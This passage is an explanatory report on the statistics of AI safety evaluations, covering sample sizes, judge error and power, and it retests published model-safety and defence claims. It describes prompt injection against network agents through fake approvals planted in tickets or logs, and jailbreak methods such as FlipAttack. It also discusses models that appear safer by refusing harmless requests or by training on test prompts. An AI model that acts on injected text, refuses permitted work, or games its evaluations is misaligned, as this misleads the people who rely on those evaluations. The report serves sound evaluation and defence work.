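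Using the human labels directly may be better. If a judge is right 90% of the time on both safe and unsafe answers, a formula from Lee and colleagues shows that human labels alone give a more precise estimate whenever the true unsafe rate is below about 17%, even if the judge can label an unlimited number of answers. Many safety evaluations have unsafe rates in that range.

To test whether the unsafe rate is below a fixed limit, *Noisy but Valid* (2026) adjusts the pass mark to allow for uncertainty in the judge's error rates. When an evaluation has both prompt families and an imperfect judge, evaluators can adapt a bootstrap from *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026). Each round resamples whole families, draws new values of the judge's sensitivity and specificity from their binomial distributions, and uses these values to correct the unsafe rate. The middle 95% of the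 corrected rates forms the 95% confidence interval.

The same judge needs to score both models even when no calibration data exist. *Hidden Measurement Error* attributes 43.8% of the variance in a safety test with 141 answers and three judges to the choice of judge. Another 16.7% comes from judges disagreeing about particular answers, which using the same judge throughout doesn't remove. Using three judges and three prompt wordings would roughly halve the standard error, at nine times the cost.

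At-least-once rates are especially sensitive to false positives. If a judge wrongly flags 2% of safe answers and its mistakes are independent, a perfectly safe model tried 50 times per prompt would have an at-least-once rate of 64%. When *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) corrects for false positives in such tests, the success rates of several attack methods fall sharply. It recommends collecting several flagged answers per prompt instead of stopping at the first.

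### Rates that measure different things

Confidence intervals don't help if the two rates measure different quantities. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to a medical trial that compares two-year survival with a new drug to three-year survival with the old one. They argue that attack success rates can be compared only if the underlying quantities are comparable and each measurement is a valid estimate of its quantity.

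To check the first condition, evaluators must specify what counts as harm, which population of requests they care about, and under what conditions the model answers. A difference in any of these can separate two intervals. For example, suppose a developer tests the old model alone and the new one behind a filter that blocks half of all unsafe answers. Even if the models are identical, the unsafe rate falls from 12% to 6% because the filter makes the product safer. OpenAI warns that its figures for GPT-5.5 cover the model without its other safeguards, and expects lower rates in actual use.

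The software around an AI agent matters in the same way. The published intervals for the Terminal-Bench 2.0 ranking reflect only the variation between repeated runs, and they separate 4 of the 16 neighbouring pairs of models. *Hidden Measurement Error* adds the variation between tasks and between versions of the surrounding software, and the intervals then overlap for all 16 pairs.

Tests also change over time. OpenAI updated some of its alignment evaluations in September 2026, after releasing GPT-6 Astra, and then published Astra's results on the new versions. Without those results, any difference between Astra's original score and a later model's score could be partly due to the changed test.

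The second condition, valid measurement, depends on the prompts as well as the judge. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published set of 160 "harmful" prompts, on which models gave supposedly unsafe answers 31% to 52% of the time without any attack. Some of the prompts were harmless, such as a request for tips on using adult dating apps. Of ten prompts about political activities, the researchers judged that answering one would clearly break OpenAI's policy, answering two clearly would not, and the other seven were borderline.

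With such prompts, a model can lower its unsafe rate by refusing harmless requests. Suppose 30 of the developer's 36 "unsafe" answers were harmless replies about dating, and the new model refuses everything on that subject. Its unsafe rate falls from 12% to 2%, and the intervals are far apart, but it still gives the same six harmful answers. To catch this, people should check whether answering each prompt would cause harm, and the developer should also measure how often the model refuses reasonable requests.

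### Training on the test prompts

Many safety test sets are public, so their prompts can end up in a model's training data by accident or on purpose. Suppose the developer's safety training included 200 of the 300 test prompts, and the new model has learned to refuse all 200. On the other 100, it still gives unsafe answers 12% of the time. The count falls from 36 to 12, as in the example at the start of this section, but the unsafe rate on new prompts is still 12%.

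Repeats and pairing can't reveal this, because the model does answer those prompts safely. The interval is accurate for the fixed list of 300 prompts but wrong for the wider population of prompts. *Hidden Measurement Error* cites a similar pattern on Chatbot Arena, where training on data from the site improved performance on Arena-style prompts by up to 112% without matching gains on other tests.

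The developer needs prompts that training never used, and a random split of one collection may not provide them. Qiu separated pilot and test templates within each difficulty level, but later found that most of the original questions behind the pilot templates also appeared in the test data at another level. This overlap made one of the corrections look better than it was. Similarly, if the training data contain one variant of a jailbreak template, the other variants are not new prompts, so the developer should hold out whole templates and every prompt derived from them.

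## How many prompts and repeats does a claimed reduction need?

To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the unsafe rate from 12% to 6%, the developer needs about 356 prompts per model if the two runs use different prompts, or about 187 if both models answer the same ones. Requiring the 95% intervals to be separated raises the number for different prompts from 356 to 577. The running example's 300 prompts are slightly too few for runs with different prompts, but more than enough for a paired comparison.

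### Prompts needed for a fall from 12% to 6%

If a safety change has no effect, the observed gap between the two rates varies around zero, and the test is significant when the gap exceeds 1.96 standard errors. If the change works, the gap varies around the true reduction, δ. Since 80% of a bell curve lies above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its centre, the test has 80% power when

δ = 1.96 × (standard error with no effect) + 0.84 × (standard error with the real reduction)

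Both standard errors shrink with the square root of n. For separate prompts, with true rates p₁ and p₂ and their average p̄, solving for n gives

n = [1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]²/δ²

For 12% and 6%, the square in the numerator is (0.793 + 0.339)², or 1.281. Dividing by 0.06² gives 356 prompts per model.

When both models answer the same prompts, the sample size depends on d, the share of prompts that are discordant:

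n = [1.96√d + 0.84√(d − δ²)]²/δ²

The paired results with 26 discordant prompts out of 300 have d = 8.7%, so n is 187. If the models failed on mostly different prompts, with 50 discordant out of 300, n would be 361, and testing both models on the same prompts would not reduce it. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) similarly concludes from tests of video models that the smallest detectable difference depends on which two systems are compared, because a smaller gap can be detected between systems that seldom disagree.

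Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, compared the two formulas on 40 pairs of models from a public leaderboard and found that the unpaired formula required a median of 2.15 times as many questions as the paired one. Kotawala also warns of a shortcut that takes a sample size based on one model's variance and multiplies it by 1 minus the correlation. This leaves out the other model's variance, so it gives about half the required sample size, or roughly 90 prompts instead of 187 in the running example.

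The overlap rule needs a larger gap, 1.96 times the sum of the two separate standard errors, so the formula becomes

n = [1.96(√(p₁(1 − p₁)) + √(p₂(1 − p₂))) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]²/δ²

For a fall from 12% to 6%, requiring separated intervals takes 577 prompts per model, 62% more than testing the difference directly. The gap is larger when both models get the same prompts. Separated intervals then take about 503 prompts, compared with 187 for the McNemar test, because pairing makes the estimated difference more precise but doesn't narrow the two individual intervals.

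These figures assume unrelated prompts and a single planned comparison. If the prompts come in families, the developer multiplies n by the design effect. Ten variants per template and a ρ of only 0.1 give a design effect of 1.9, which raises the requirement from 356 prompts to about 680. A developer who tests ten harm categories at the Bonferroni threshold of 0.005 replaces the critical value of 1.96 with 2.81 and needs about 600 prompts in each category.

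### The smallest fall a test can detect

Often the test set already exists, and the developer wants to know what size of reduction it can detect. For each baseline unsafe rate, the table gives the rate it must fall to for a test on separate prompts to have about 80% power.

| Rate before | 100 prompts per model | 300 prompts per model | 1,000 prompts per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | no fall is large enough | nearly 0% | 0.6% (1.4 points) |
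| 12% | 2.0% (10.0 points) | 5.5% (6.5 points) | 8.2% (3.8 points) |
| 40% | 21.8% (18.2 points) | 29.1% (10.9 points) | 34.0% (6.0 points) |

With 300 prompts, an unsafe rate of 12% has to fall by more than half for the test to detect the change reliably, while a rate of 40% has to fall by only about a quarter. The formula is inaccurate for the first two cells of the 2% row, so we calculated those from exact binomial probabilities. If a change removed every unsafe answer from a model with a 2% unsafe rate, the two-proportion test would give a significant result only 14% of the time with 100 prompts and 85% of the time with 300. Fisher's exact test would detect the change 56% of the time with 300 prompts.

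Using the same prompts in both evaluations makes smaller reductions detectable. If 8.7% of prompts are discordant, meaning the response is unsafe in only one of the two evaluations, 300 shared prompts are enough to detect a fall of about 4.8 percentage points, compared with 6.5 for separate prompts. The test can also detect smaller falls, but it will miss them more than 20% of the time.

### Why rare harms need far larger sets

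Detecting a halving of a low baseline rate p takes about 47/p separate prompts per model, which is enough to expect about 47 unsafe answers before the change. That means a few hundred prompts at a baseline of 12%, about 4,670 at 1% (as Kaur also calculates), and about 47,000 at 0.1%.

Public test sets are much smaller than that. In Kaur's simulations of a halving from 1%, AdvBench, with 520 prompts, had 23% power, and HarmBench, a similar collection with 400 prompts, had 19%. These figures match a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would lower AdvBench's power to about 15%. A developer can show that a rate is below 1% with 299 answers, all safe, but showing that it has halved from 1% takes more than 15 times as many prompts for each model.

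Using harder prompts increases statistical power more efficiently than adding prompts. If the developer picks requests on which models fail 12% of the time instead of 1%, detecting a halving of the failure rate takes 356 prompts instead of 4,670. The result then describes hard requests, and the reduction may not carry over to ordinary ones.

### Why significant results from small tests exaggerate

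Suppose a safety change lowers the true unsafe rate from 12% to 10%, and the developer tests it with 300 separate prompts per run. The test's power is only about 12%. A gap must reach about 5 points to be significant, so every significant reduction is at least two and a half times the true one. The average size of a significant change is about 6 points, three times the true reduction, and about one in 40 significant results shows an increase. The developer's observed fall of 6 points is therefore about what we would expect from a significant result if the true fall were 2 points.

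Statistically significant results from low-powered studies tend to overstate the true effect, which statisticians call the winner's curse. *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage* (2020) measures this for medical trials. At the median power of 13%, a significant result overstates the effect by a factor of about 2.9 on average, compared with about 1.12 at 80% power.

Confidence intervals don't correct this exaggeration. *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink* (2020) shows that when power is below 50%, the 95% intervals of significant results contain the true effect less than 95% of the time. It also notes that a stricter threshold can make the exaggeration worse, because it lowers power further. The overlap rule has this effect, since in the example with a true fall of 2 points, the intervals would separate only if the observed gap reached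 about 7 points.

A developer who plans the next evaluation around an exaggerated result will use too few prompts. Detecting a fall from 12% to 6% takes 356 prompts per model, but if the true fall is only to 10%, detecting it would take about 3,840. Planning for the smallest reduction that would matter in practice is safer.

A barely significant result is another warning sign. Kotawala cites two models that differed by 0.46 points on the 10,042 questions of HellaSwag, a common-sense reasoning test, with p = 0.049. The comparison used about half the questions needed for 80% power to detect a gap that size. The same is true of any result with p just below 0.05, because the observed gap is about 1.96 standard errors, 80% power requires 2.80, and (1.96/2.80)² is about one half.

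### New prompts or more answers to the old ones?

A budget has to cover both writing prompts and sampling answers. For n prompts with K answers each, the total cost is

n × (cost per prompt + K × cost per answer)

where the cost per answer includes judging it. The variance of one model's unsafe rate is (between-prompt variance + within-prompt variance/K)/n. Multiplying the two expressions and minimising over K gives the best number of answers per prompt:

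K = √[(within-prompt variance/between-prompt variance) × (cost per prompt/cost per answer)]

If new prompts take no extra effort, it is best to collect one answer per prompt. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) derives the same rule for a fixed total number of answers. Adding a new prompt reduces the variance from sampling prompts as well as the variance from sampling answers, while repeating an old prompt reduces only the latter. Another variant of an old template doesn't count as a new prompt here.

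With the running example's ρ of 0.6, getting a second answer per prompt reduces the standard error for a given budget only if writing a prompt costs more than three answers. The table shows standard errors for the 6% unsafe rate, in percentage points. The budget in each pair of columns is fixed at the cost of 300 prompts with five answers each.

| Answers per prompt | Prompts, if writing them is free | Standard error | Prompts, if each costs as much as 40 answers | Standard error |
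|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,500 | 0.61 | 329 | 1.31 |
| 2 | 750 | 0.78 | 321 | 1.18 |
| 5 | 300 | 1.13 | 300 | 1.13 |
| 10 | 150 | 1.55 | 270 | 1.16 |
| 20 | 75 | 2.16 | 225 | 1.25 |

If new prompts take no effort to write, asking each one five times nearly doubles the standard error compared with getting the same total number of answers from different prompts, one each. Five answers per prompt is best when prompts take a lot of effort to write, but anything from two to ten is almost as good.

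Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, found a similarly flat curve for 16 models on 99 programming problems with five runs each. Five runs were the best choice if a problem cost about as much as 88 runs. Compared with the best choice, using five would widen the interval by only 1.3% if problems cost ten times more than that, and by 9% if they cost ten times less. For the median model, unlimited runs would narrow the interval by at most 14%, because the models got the same result on all five runs for about 80% of the problems. The temperature was 0.3, and repeats would probably help more at higher temperatures.

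Zhou and colleagues conclude that the main reason to repeat runs is to measure the two variances separately, which a single run can't do. Using two or three runs on half of their problems, they estimated ρ for the other half with an average error of about 0.1. A developer can estimate ρ the same way in a small pilot, then spend most of the budget on new prompts.

### When are repeats the better buy?

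An experiment in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* seems to settle the matter in favour of new prompts. It simulated three ways to spend the same number of calls on estimating a model's accuracy on MMLU, using a pool of 200 of its multiple-choice questions:

- ask each question three times with one wording
- ask each question once and use as many questions as possible
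- run a pilot on 30 questions, estimate the sources of variance, and plan the rest from that.

In the pilot, differences between questions caused about 80% of the variance. The planned allocation therefore used its calls on new questions until the pool ran out, then on new wordings of the same questions. Asking each question three times gave 1.6 to 2.4 times the error of the planned allocation at every budget, mostly because using a third as many questions multiplies the standard error by √3, or about 1.7. Asking each question once stopped reducing the error when the questions ran out, and at large budgets the planned allocation had half the error of that strategy.

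A projection for the safety test with 141 answers also shows little gain from adding more wordings and repeats. With three judges, going from three prompt wordings to five and repeating every call eight times would cut the standard error by only another 5%, at 120 times the cost of the original single-judge test.

Wang, by contrast, found that averaging repeated answers makes paired comparisons much more precise. One example uses the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified to compare two models trained from the same starting point. With one answer per task, the paired difference had a z of 1.7, which is not significant. Averaging over five consecutive training checkpoints raised z to 3.5.

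The results are compatible because the two experiments estimate different things. MMLU accuracy is a single score, and most of its variance comes from the choice of questions. When two similar models are compared on the same questions, much of that variance cancels out, leaving the randomness in their answers. Wang's comparison also used a fixed set of tasks, so the alternative to averaging several answers per task was to use just one, whereas in the MMLU experiment it was to ask a new question.

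The paired version of the running example shows both effects. Miller gives a sample-size formula that includes repeats:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [variance of (x_A − x_B) + (within_A + within_B)/K]/δ²

With one answer per prompt from each model, the developer needs about 180 shared prompts to detect the fall from 12% to 6%. With five answers per prompt from each model, about 70 prompts are enough, although the normal approximation is shaky with so few. But the five-answer design needs 700 answers in total, compared with 360, so even in a paired comparison, one answer per prompt is the better choice if new prompts are free. If a prompt costs as much as 40 answers, the five-answer design costs less than half as much as the one-answer design. A second answer from each model reduces the total cost once a prompt costs slightly more than one answer, which is a much lower break-even point than for a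 single rate.

If the number of prompts is fixed, repeats are the only way to gain power. In Miller's example with 198 questions, sampling ten answers per question instead of one lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. But Miller's stated assumptions give 12.9 and 6.8, so repeats help slightly more than Miller reports.

Repeats are also the better choice when the claim concerns only the prompts on the list, such as known jailbreaks. The choice of prompts then adds no uncertainty, and more answers per prompt can shrink the standard error towards zero. Repeats can reveal failures that a single pass would miss. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sampling 10,000 answers to each of 313 harmful prompts increased the number of prompts with at least one harmful answer by a factor of 6 to 60.

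For a fixed list, repeating only some of the prompts can be enough. Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, estimated average scores over five planned runs of 880 coding tasks from 1,100 outputs, by running every task once and a random 220 a second time. Close agreement between the paired runs is evidence that the unseen runs would agree too, which justifies a narrower interval. Their intervals were narrower on average than those from uniform random sampling for 15 of 16 model configurations, by a median of 30.6%.

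*How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) finds that, for a fixed total number of responses, collecting as many as 100 per item can make comparisons more reproducible than collecting fewer per item on more items. This appears to contradict the rule that each prompt should be answered only once when new prompts are readily available. The study simulates human raters and uses several metrics. For a plain average such as the unsafe rate, with independent prompts, the variance formula shows that using fewer prompts with more responses each cannot improve precision at a fixed total. The advantage therefore presumably comes from metrics that use the responses to an item differently.

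### Letting early answers decide where to repeat

Adaptive methods choose which prompt to repeat next based on the answers so far. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (Kher, Wu and colleagues, 2026) keeps a Beta distribution for each prompt's refusal probability and picks the prompt whose next answer should reduce the overall uncertainty most.

On 100 harmful prompts from JailbreakBench, a public jailbreak test, the method was no better than going through the prompts in order for estimating how many GPT-4o mini refuses more than 95% of the time. The model refused most of the prompts almost every time, and confirming a refusal rate above 95% takes many answers for each such prompt. The usual one-sided calculation requires 59 refusals in a row, compared with 14 for a threshold of 80%. With thresholds of 80% or lower, the method needed 54% to 84% fewer answers because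 it could quickly move on from the clear cases and concentrate on the doubtful ones.

A developer comparing two models shouldn't run such a method on each one separately, since the models would then answer the same prompt different numbers of times. Kher and colleagues instead choose each prompt for both models together. In a simulation with a very small budget, this identified the better model 84% of the time, compared with 73% for going through the prompts in order.

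*Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes a tool from the UK AI Security Institute that stops sampling a prompt once its estimate is precise or stable enough. On an evaluation with 200 prompts and ten planned answers to each, the tool removed between 57% and 97% of the answers, depending on the settings, and reached equivalent conclusions. It stops less readily as the measured rate approaches zero, where one rare event can change the result. This matters in safety evaluations because a prompt that gets three safe answers may still produce an unsafe one. Stopping early does not reduce the uncertainty that comes from having only 100 or 200 prompts.

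## Do recent published reductions hold up when retested?

Anthropic's claim that Claude Opus 4.1 gives fewer unsafe answers than Claude Opus 4 holds up when recalculated from the published numbers, and so do several newer claims. However, published margins of error are often too narrow because evaluators count related answers as if they came from separate prompts. Correcting this rarely matters for a fall of 20 percentage points, but it can leave a smaller fall indistinguishable from chance.

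### Claude Opus 4.1 against Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025) reports that Opus 4.1 gave harmless responses to 98.76% (± 0.29%) of harmful requests in English, compared with 97.27% (± 0.43%) for Opus 4. The unsafe rate therefore fell from 2.73% to 1.24%, a reduction of 1.49 points, or slightly more than half.

Anthropic doesn't define the ± beside these rates. It could be one standard error or half the width of a 95% interval, and the strength of the evidence depends on which it is.

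| | If ± is a standard error | If ± is a 95% half-width |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error of the difference | √(0.29² + 0.43²) = 0.52 points | 0.52/1.96 = 0.26 points |
| z | 2.9 | 5.6 |
| p-value | 0.004 | below 0.0000001 |
| 95% interval for the reduction | 0.5–2.5 points | 1.0–2.0 points |

The reduction is significant under both readings, and the two models' 95% intervals are separate under both.

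A neighbouring table of how often the models refused harmless requests makes the half-width reading much more likely. It lists refusal rates of 0.01% ± 0.07% for Opus 4 in one setting and 0.13% ± 0.15% for Opus 4.1 in another. Both margins are larger than their rates, which is impossible for an ordinary standard error. With one refusal in n answers, the rate and the standard error are both about 1/n, and with more refusals the standard error becomes a smaller fraction of the rate. The margins therefore probably come from an interval formula that stays wide near zero, as Wilson's does. Several charts in the same document also label their error bars as 95% intervals.

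If the margins are half-widths of the confidence intervals, the binomial formula implies about 5,500 answers per model. Half the answers use standard thinking and half use extended thinking, in which the model reasons for longer before it answers. For Opus 4.1, the margins in the two settings are 0.46 and 0.36 points, and √(0.46² + 0.36²)/2 gives the published overall margin of 0.29. This formula treats the two settings as independent samples. If both used the same prompts, some prompts would tend to fail in both, and the true margin would be wider.

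The most important missing figure is the number of different prompts. The reduction would become non-significant if correlation between answers to the same prompt increased the variance about eightfold, as would happen with ten answers per prompt and an intraclass correlation of 0.8. Using the same prompts for both models would instead reduce the variance of the difference between their unsafe rates.

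Anthropic also added policy areas and replaced a small share of the prompts after releasing Opus 4, but doesn't say whether it retested Opus 4 afterward. If it reused Opus 4's old answers, the changed prompts could account for part of the difference.

Opus 4.1 doesn't seem to have become safer by refusing more harmless requests. It refused 0.08% of them, compared with 0.05% for Opus 4, a difference of 0.03 ± 0.11 percentage points.

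A second claim in the same document cannot be retested because the document gives only the relative reduction. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.1 cooperated with serious misuse about 25% less often than Opus 4 in simulated conversations. Another model generated 1,160 conversations with each model from 290 starting instructions. If all the conversations were independent, a 25% fall would be significant only if Opus 4 had cooperated in at least 8.6% of its conversations, or about 100. Conversations that share a starting instruction probably have similar outcomes, which would raise that threshold, although comparing the models instruction by instruction could lower it.

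### Claude Opus 5 against Claude Opus 4.8

In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports the same kind of test in seven languages, but this time the unsafe rate rose. The API is the developer interface, used here without a system prompt, and claude.ai is the consumer product, which has a system prompt.

| | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Rise | z if ± is a standard error | z if ± is a 95% half-width |
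|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| API | 2.54% ± 0.13% | 3.66% ± 0.16% | 1.12 points | 5.4 | 10.7 |
| claude.ai | 1.21% ± 0.09% | 1.46% ± 0.14% | 0.25 points | 1.5 | 2.9 |

The unsafe rate on the API clearly rose under either reading. Anthropic describes Opus 5's harmless rate as "slightly below" that of recent models, and attributes the gap mainly to answers about illegal substances and disordered eating. The absolute change is small, but Opus 5 gave about 44% more unsafe answers than Opus 4.8.

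On claude.ai, the result depends on what ± means. The p-value is 0.13 if the margins are standard errors and 0.003 if they are half-widths of 95% intervals. Half-widths are again more likely, since one refusal rate in the card is 0.12% ± 0.15%. The two intervals for claude.ai would then be barely separated.

Even so, the claude.ai comparison is weak because Anthropic combines results with thinking on and off for models that offer both, while Opus 5 always has thinking on in claude.ai. The margins imply about 28,000 answers for Opus 5 and 57,000 for Opus 4.8, which is consistent with testing Opus 5 in one setting and Opus 4.8 in two. Both models in the 2025 test had lower unsafe rates with extended thinking. If that pattern still holds, the comparison favours Opus 5, and the rise between matching settings would be larger than 0.25 points.

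If the prompts in the seven languages are translations of one another, their results are correlated. If this correlation made the standard error 1.88 times as large, as in Miller's multilingual maths test, z on claude.ai would fall from 2.9 to about 1.6, and the difference would no longer be significant. On the API, z would fall from 10.7 to 5.7, so the rise there would still be significant.

Reporting has improved in some ways since 2025. The newer test covers more languages, separates the model from the consumer product, and seems to use about ten times as many answers. But Anthropic still does not define ± or report the number of prompts and repeats or an interval for the difference. It notes that earlier models' scores have changed because it updates its tests, so it is safer to compare models within one system card than across two.

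### Claude Haiku 5.5: results with counts

The October 2026 model summaries from Anthropic (2026) include more of the necessary numbers. In one test, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 received the same type of task, 61 harmful coding requests with ten runs each. Haiku 5.5 refused in 84.3% of runs and Haiku 4.5 in 66.6%, which match 96 and 204 unrefused runs out of 610 per model.

Treating all 610 runs as independent gives z = 7.2, which greatly overstates the evidence because the runs came from only 61 requests. The most cautious correction assumes that all ten runs of a request end the same way, leaving each model with only 61 independent results. This gives z = 2.3 and a p-value of 0.02, even without a paired comparison. The two Wilson intervals then overlap, at 9% to 27% and 23% to 46%, but the reduction is still significant. It might not generalise, however, if many of the 61 requests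 resemble one another.

A second test used 112 harmful tasks in which the model controlled a computer. Haiku 5.5 refused 82.6% and Haiku 4.5 refused 58.9%. If each rate comes from 112 independent results, z is 3.9 and the p-value is 0.0001. No whole number of tasks out of 112 gives 82.6%, so Anthropic probably averaged more than one run per task, but the number of runs isn't in the summary.

Haiku 5.5's refusal rate was 3.1 points higher than Claude Opus 5.5's, a difference of three or four tasks out of 112. The same unpaired test gives z = 0.6, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

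Haiku 5.5 also responded safely to all 300 harmful requests about elections, both on the API and on claude.ai. The exact two-sided upper limit on the unsafe rate is 1.2% for each product.

### NetInjectBench: 240 results from 80 scenarios

*NetInjectBench* (Shayoni, Shoaib and colleagues, 2026) tested defences for AI agents that manage computer networks. An attacker hides instructions in a support ticket, log or message that the agent reads, for example by falsely claiming that a manager has approved a change. The agent then chooses a tool, and the researchers record whether the action is unsafe.

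They ran 80 attack scenarios on three small models at temperature 0. Without a defence, 198 of the 240 actions were unsafe. Four of the defences work as follows:

- Prompt-only safety tells the model not to trust the text it reads.
- Spotlighting also puts markers around that text.
- The Two-Pass Judge asks the same model to review the proposed action without seeing the text.
- The static allowlist blocks every configuration change.

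A fifth defence, the policy gate, is a program that checks the official approval record before it allows a change. The researchers' percentages correspond to these counts of unsafe actions:

| Defence | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Total | Published Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt-only safety | 51/80 | 3/80 | 7/78 | 61/238 | 20.5–31.5% |
| Spotlighting | 39/80 | 1/80 | 4/80 | 44/240 | 13.8–23.7% |
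| Two-Pass Judge | 23/80 | 0/80 | 1/80 | 24/240 | 6.6–14.6% |
| Static allowlist | 4/80 | 4/80 | 4/80 | 12/240 | 2.9–8.5% |
| Policy gate | 0/80 | 0/80 | 0/80 | 0/240 | 0–1.6% |

The policy gate's upper limit of 1.58% is a Wilson limit that treats the 240 results as independent. For a new scenario, 80 is the safer sample size, which raises the limit to 4.6%. Neither limit is very informative, because the gate follows fixed rules that block any attack without a valid approval. Shayoni and colleagues acknowledge that the result depends on trustworthy approval records. The main risk is that an attacker alters those records, and none of the 240 attacks tried to do so.

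In the researchers' McNemar test of the policy gate against the static allowlist, 12 actions were unsafe only with the allowlist and none were unsafe only with the gate (p = 0.001). All 12 came from the same four scenarios, each tested on three models, in which the attacker wanted information about the network's layout. The allowlist doesn't block such requests, so it failed every time. Counted by scenario, the split is 4 to 0 and the exact p-value is 0.125. The gate is better on those four scenarios, but four are too few to show how much this advantage matters across other attacks.

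The unsafe rate was 25.6% with prompt-only safety and 18.3% with Spotlighting. Their intervals overlap, and an unpaired test gives p = 0.054. No paired test has been published, but the counts in the table limit what its result could be. With Qwen, prompt-only safety failed on 51 of 80 scenarios and Spotlighting failed on 39 of the same 80, so both must have failed on at least 10. The overall exact McNemar p-value therefore lies between 0.00002 and about 0.08. Even if Qwen's failures under the two defences were unrelated, both would fail on about 25 scenarios by chance, and p would be about 0.03. Spotlighting probably did reduce unsafe actions, but Qwen accounted for 12 of the 17 it removed.

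The Two-Pass Judge and the static allowlist also have overlapping intervals, although an unpaired test gives p = 0.04. The exact paired p-value is between 0.03 and 0.07, depending on how many failures the two defences share. More importantly, the allowlist had far fewer unsafe actions than the judge with Qwen but slightly more with Llama and Mistral. It also blocked all 30 legitimate changes in a separate test. The totals alone are therefore not enough to conclude that the allowlist is the better defence.

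### Membrane: when repeated runs count as new prompts

*Membrane*'s guard checks requests against stored descriptions of past attacks. Against FlipAttack, a jailbreak that rearranges characters, it let through none of 320 harmful prompts, while the best competing guard let through 25 (7.8%). An unpaired test gives z = 5.1, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

The researchers warn that 0 out of 320 is still compatible with a true rate as high as 1.2%. They kept the runs from their three seeds separate, although pooling them into 960 decisions would have lowered that limit to 0.4%.

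In another comparison, though, *Membrane* does combine the seeds. The researchers tested the guard with and without its memory on XSTest, which includes harmless prompts that look dangerous. Wrongful refusals fell from 16.0% (interval 13.6% to 18.8%) to 9.1% (7.2% to 11.3%), and the researchers cite the separation as evidence that the fall is "well outside sampling noise". The interval widths match about 750 decisions, or 250 prompts with three seeds each.

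With 250 prompts as the sample size, the Wilson intervals are 12.0% to 21.1% and 6.1% to 13.3%. They overlap, but the reduction is still statistically significant in an unpaired test (p = 0.02). Even under the very cautious assumption that the two versions failed on entirely different prompts, the McNemar test would give p of about 0.04. On the larger OR-Bench-Hard set, refusals fell from 56.9% to 33.5%, and the intervals remain far apart after the same correction to the sample size.

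Some of the smaller gains are less certain. *Membrane* ranks guards by F1, a score that combines how often a guard blocks harmful requests and how often it admits harmless ones. It reports the highest F1 for its own guard against all six attacks. Against AutoDAN-Turbo, an automated jailbreak method, its guard scores 87.4 and the closest competitor scores 86.5. If the results are independent, the margin of error on this 0.9-point lead is about ±3.9 points, so the data don't show which guard is better.

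The researchers also let the guard learn from an attack it had not seen before, and report improvements in 11 of 12 tests. They count a gain as real if it exceeds the interval around the final score, but this test ignores the uncertainty in the starting score. In one test with 176 harmful and 176 harmless agent tasks, F1 rose from 80.5 to 85.3. Including both uncertainties and treating the two scores as independent gives a gain of 4.8 ± 5.8 points, a range that includes zero. A correlation of 0.5 between the scores would make the gain significant, but the paper doesn't include the paired results needed to check.

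The choice of judge can change results by more than any of these margins. The researchers repeated 14,584 stored judgements with a second language model. The guards' results on agent tasks changed by at most 0.3 points, but the success rate of attacks on the unguarded model in the main jailbreak test rose by 10.4 points. That is nearly twice the largest sampling margin for 320 prompts, so the choice of judge could distort a comparison between the guard and no guard more than chance would.

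### Results of the retests

| Claim | Published evidence | Retest | Missing information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.1 has a lower unsafe rate than Opus 4 (Anthropic) | 1.24% ± 0.29% against 2.73% ± 0.43% | Holds; z = 5.6, or 2.9 if ± is a standard error | Meaning of ±, number of prompts, repeats, shared prompts |
| Opus 4.1 cooperates with misuse 25% less often (Anthropic) | 1,160 conversations per model from 290 instructions | Can't be tested | Both rates |
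| Opus 5's harmless rate is slightly below that of recent models on the API (Anthropic) | Unsafe rate of 3.66% ± 0.16%, against 2.54% ± 0.13% for Opus 4.8 | Clear rise in unsafe answers | Meaning of ±, number of prompts, links between translations |
| Haiku 5.5 refuses more harmful coding requests than Haiku 4.5 (Anthropic) | 84.3% against 66.6%; 61 requests, ten runs each | Holds; p = 0.02 at the most cautious | Results for each request |
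| The policy gate allows fewer unsafe actions than the allowlist (Shayoni and colleagues) | 0 against 12 of 240; p = 0.001 | p = 0.125 when counted by scenario | More scenarios of the kind that separate them |
| Spotlighting allows fewer unsafe actions than prompt-only safety (Shayoni and colleagues) | 18.3% against 25.6%; overlapping intervals | Probably holds, mainly because of one model | Paired counts |
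| The guard's memory reduces wrongful refusals on XSTest (*Membrane*) | 9.1% against 16.0%; separate intervals from pooled seeds | Holds; p = 0.02, although the corrected intervals overlap | Paired counts |
| The guard has the best F1 against AutoDAN-Turbo (*Membrane*) | 87.4 against 86.5 | Not established | Paired results and an interval for the difference |
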